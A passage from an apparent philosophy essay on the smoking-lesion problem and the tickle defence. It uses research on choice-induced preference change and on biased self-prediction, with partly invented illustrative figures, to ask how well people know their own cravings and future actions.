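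The part of the shift that reflects existing tastes matters more for the smoker. These students had studied the prints and reported how much they liked them, but their choices still carried information about their tastes that the reports had missed. This happened even though the reports were fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.86 between a person's two rankings among the 40 students in the first study who chose last. If someone's sense of her own taste is as noisy as such a ranking, she can learn from her choice, because it is a second measurement of that taste. A smoker who knows only roughly how strong her craving is could therefore learn from lighting up that it is stronger than she thought, which would make it more likely that she has the gene.

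Whether she is in this position depends on where the noise comes from. She may know exactly how much she likes two prints and still be sloppy when she has to put 15 in order. A researcher would then learn more about her taste from her choice, but she would learn nothing new. The experiments measure what people report, which can be less than what they know.

### Does choosing change the taste as well?

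Later researchers accepted that the old design was flawed but disagreed about how much of the effect would remain once the flaw was fixed. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that Chen and Risen's theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, though they can prove it for a particular case. They also note that spreading appears when people choose blind, without knowing which item is which. A blind choice can't reveal a taste, so something else must cause the spreading. The figures for the Monet and the Chagall therefore illustrate how noise can produce spreading, but don't prove that it always does.

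Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of studies designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* analysed long series of choices between foods. The best predictions of a person's later choices came from assuming that each choice made the chosen food slightly more valuable to her and the rejected food slightly less. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences*, which asked participants to compare the items directly instead of inferring from equal ratings that they liked them equally, found no sign that choosing changed their preferences.

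Researchers often find the most spreading when the decision is hard. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, the effect is particularly large if the options are close in value or people are unsure what they are worth. That fits the idea that people need to justify a close decision to themselves, but it also fits Chen and Risen's objection, because a choice reveals more when the options are ranked close together. If the Monet were ranked first and the Chagall fifteenth, nearly everyone would choose the Monet, and the choice would reveal almost nothing that the ranking hadn't.

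Choice blindness experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides which option a person believes she chose. Hall and colleagues mention that false feedback of this kind substantially changed people's preferences when they faced the same choice again. Since the participants had rejected the item at first, an earlier liking for it can't explain why they later favoured it. Grassi and colleagues suspect that some participants had noticed the swap and changed their minds, or had forgotten what they first chose. If a participant changed her mind because she was handed the other option, her preference still changed, but not because she believed she had chosen it.

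Taken together, the later studies make it likely that choosing changes tastes somewhat, though by less than the original experiments suggested. This affects when a taste is good evidence of a common cause. Suppose a woman who doesn't care for tobacco smokes at a party on a dare, and then comes to like it a little because she chose it. Her new liking is partly a result of the choice, so it is weaker evidence of the gene than a liking from before she ever smoked would have been. She would learn more about her genes from how she felt about tobacco before she started smoking.

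### Eighty-three in a hundred would buy a daffodil

Knowing one's tastes differs from knowing what one will do. In their 2000 paper *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to forecast how generous they and their peers would be, then compared the forecasts with what people did.

| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
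| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donation out of a $5 payment | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

People expected to be kinder than others, but their forecasts for others were much more accurate than their forecasts for themselves. Epley and Dunning traced this partly to how people use base rates, which are figures for how often people in general do something. Participants used base rates to predict other people's behavior but were unwilling to use them to predict their own.

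This seems at odds with the false consensus effect, in which people treat their own choice as a good guide to everyone else's. Dawes's argument from symmetry implies that learning that 39% of people defect should give a woman evidence that she might defect too. People seem to accept inferences from their own choices to other people's but resist inferences from other people's choices to their own.

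Even when people are too optimistic as a group, each may predict her own choice better than a stranger would. Suppose that 83 of 100 students say they will buy a daffodil and 43 do, all of them among the 83. The students are then right about themselves in 60 cases, the 43 who said yes and bought one and the 17 who said no and didn't. A stranger who knows only that 43 of the 100 will buy does best to guess "no" for every student, and is right in 57 cases. The students do slightly better because the stranger doesn't know which of them have no interest in daffodils.

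In a second paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found a pattern like this in four experiments. People's predictions about themselves were more biased than predictions about others, but better at separating those who would act from those who wouldn't. The best forecast would use both sources. In the daffodil example, a student who feels sure that she will buy one should put the chance at 43 in 83, or about 52%.

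This bears on Hájek's diner, who seemed to have all the evidence that the people at the next table had about what she would order, and more. She does have extra evidence, but it can make her forecast worse if it leads her to ignore the rest. Unlike the diner, Epley and Dunning's participants forecast acts that were days away or hypothetical, and even Levi thought people could forecast such acts. The participants' errors therefore can't show how accurate someone's credence is about an act she is in the middle of choosing.

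### Good intentions and a clinic across town

People may overestimate their future generosity because they misjudge how much they care about charity, or because they do care but overlook what will get in the way. Derek Koehler and Connie Poon favour the second kind of explanation in *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions* (2006). They argue that when people predict their own behaviour, they give too much weight to the current strength of their intentions and too little to the circumstances that help or hinder them in carrying those intentions out.

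Some invented figures for giving blood show what such a mistake looks like.

| | Forecast | Share who give blood |
|---|---|---|
| Strong intention, clinic next door | 90% | 60% |
| Strong intention, clinic across town | 90% | 25% |
| Weak intention, clinic next door | 50% | 45% |
| Weak intention, clinic across town | 50% | 10% |

These people are right that a strong intention makes them more likely to give blood, but it raises the true rate by only 15 points and their forecasts by 40. The distance to the clinic changes the true rate by 35 points but doesn't affect their forecasts. They make these errors without misreading their desires. A person with a strong intention could describe all her feelings about giving blood perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether she will go.

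An outsider can't observe the intention, so he has to think about the distance. This may be partly why people predict their peers with less bias. Vavova's runner, who had kept only 30% of her resolutions, could correct for the mistake by asking what happened to the other 70%. She will often find that rain or a late meeting stopped her, rather than a lack of enthusiasm in October.

The daffodil forecasts are harder to explain this way, because buying a flower takes little effort. Perhaps the students overestimated how much they cared. They may also have enjoyed saying they would buy one, since a generous forecast lets people think well of themselves without spending anything. These two sources of error are easy to separate in a table of invented figures, but either could produce a gap between $2.44 and $1.53.

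### Which mistake undermines the tickle defence?

The defence depends on what the smoker knows about her desires, so it is weaker if she misreads them. Even when she read her craving correctly four times in five, the evidential advice was still to abstain. Neither the choice blindness experiments nor Chen and Risen's rankings can show how often people read a craving correctly. A person can miss a swapped photograph without misreading her tastes, and someone who can't decide between her seventh and ninth favourite prints may have no doubt that she wants a cigarette. The experiments do suggest that people know their strong and familiar tastes best, and are least reliable about faint preferences and about their own reasons.

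An inaccurate forecast often doesn't weaken the defence. If the smoker knows that she has the craving, smoking is still the better option, even if she puts her chance of smoking at 10% when it is really 80%.

The forecast matters more if she hasn't noticed the craving. Her risk is then 75% if she smokes and 30% if she abstains. With a true 45% chance of smoking, her overall risk is about 50%, but if she is 90% sure that she will abstain, she will estimate it at 34.5%. Her overconfidence would lead her to turn down a treatment that is worth having when the risk is above 40%. If she then smoked, the news would be worse for her than for someone with an accurate forecast, because her estimate would rise by about 40 points instead of 25.

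Overlooking obstacles is most harmful when the common cause is itself the obstacle. In the case where the gene can make people smoke despite their decision, 100 people with the craving decided to abstain, and 60 of the 90 carriers among them smoked anyway. A woman who judges by the strength of her intentions will expect to do what she decides, so it won't occur to her that succeeding could be evidence about whether she has the gene. If she abstains, she will go on believing that her risk is 82%, although the risk among the 40 people who abstained was 70%. She could have learned that she was one of them only if she had first taken seriously the chance that she would fail.
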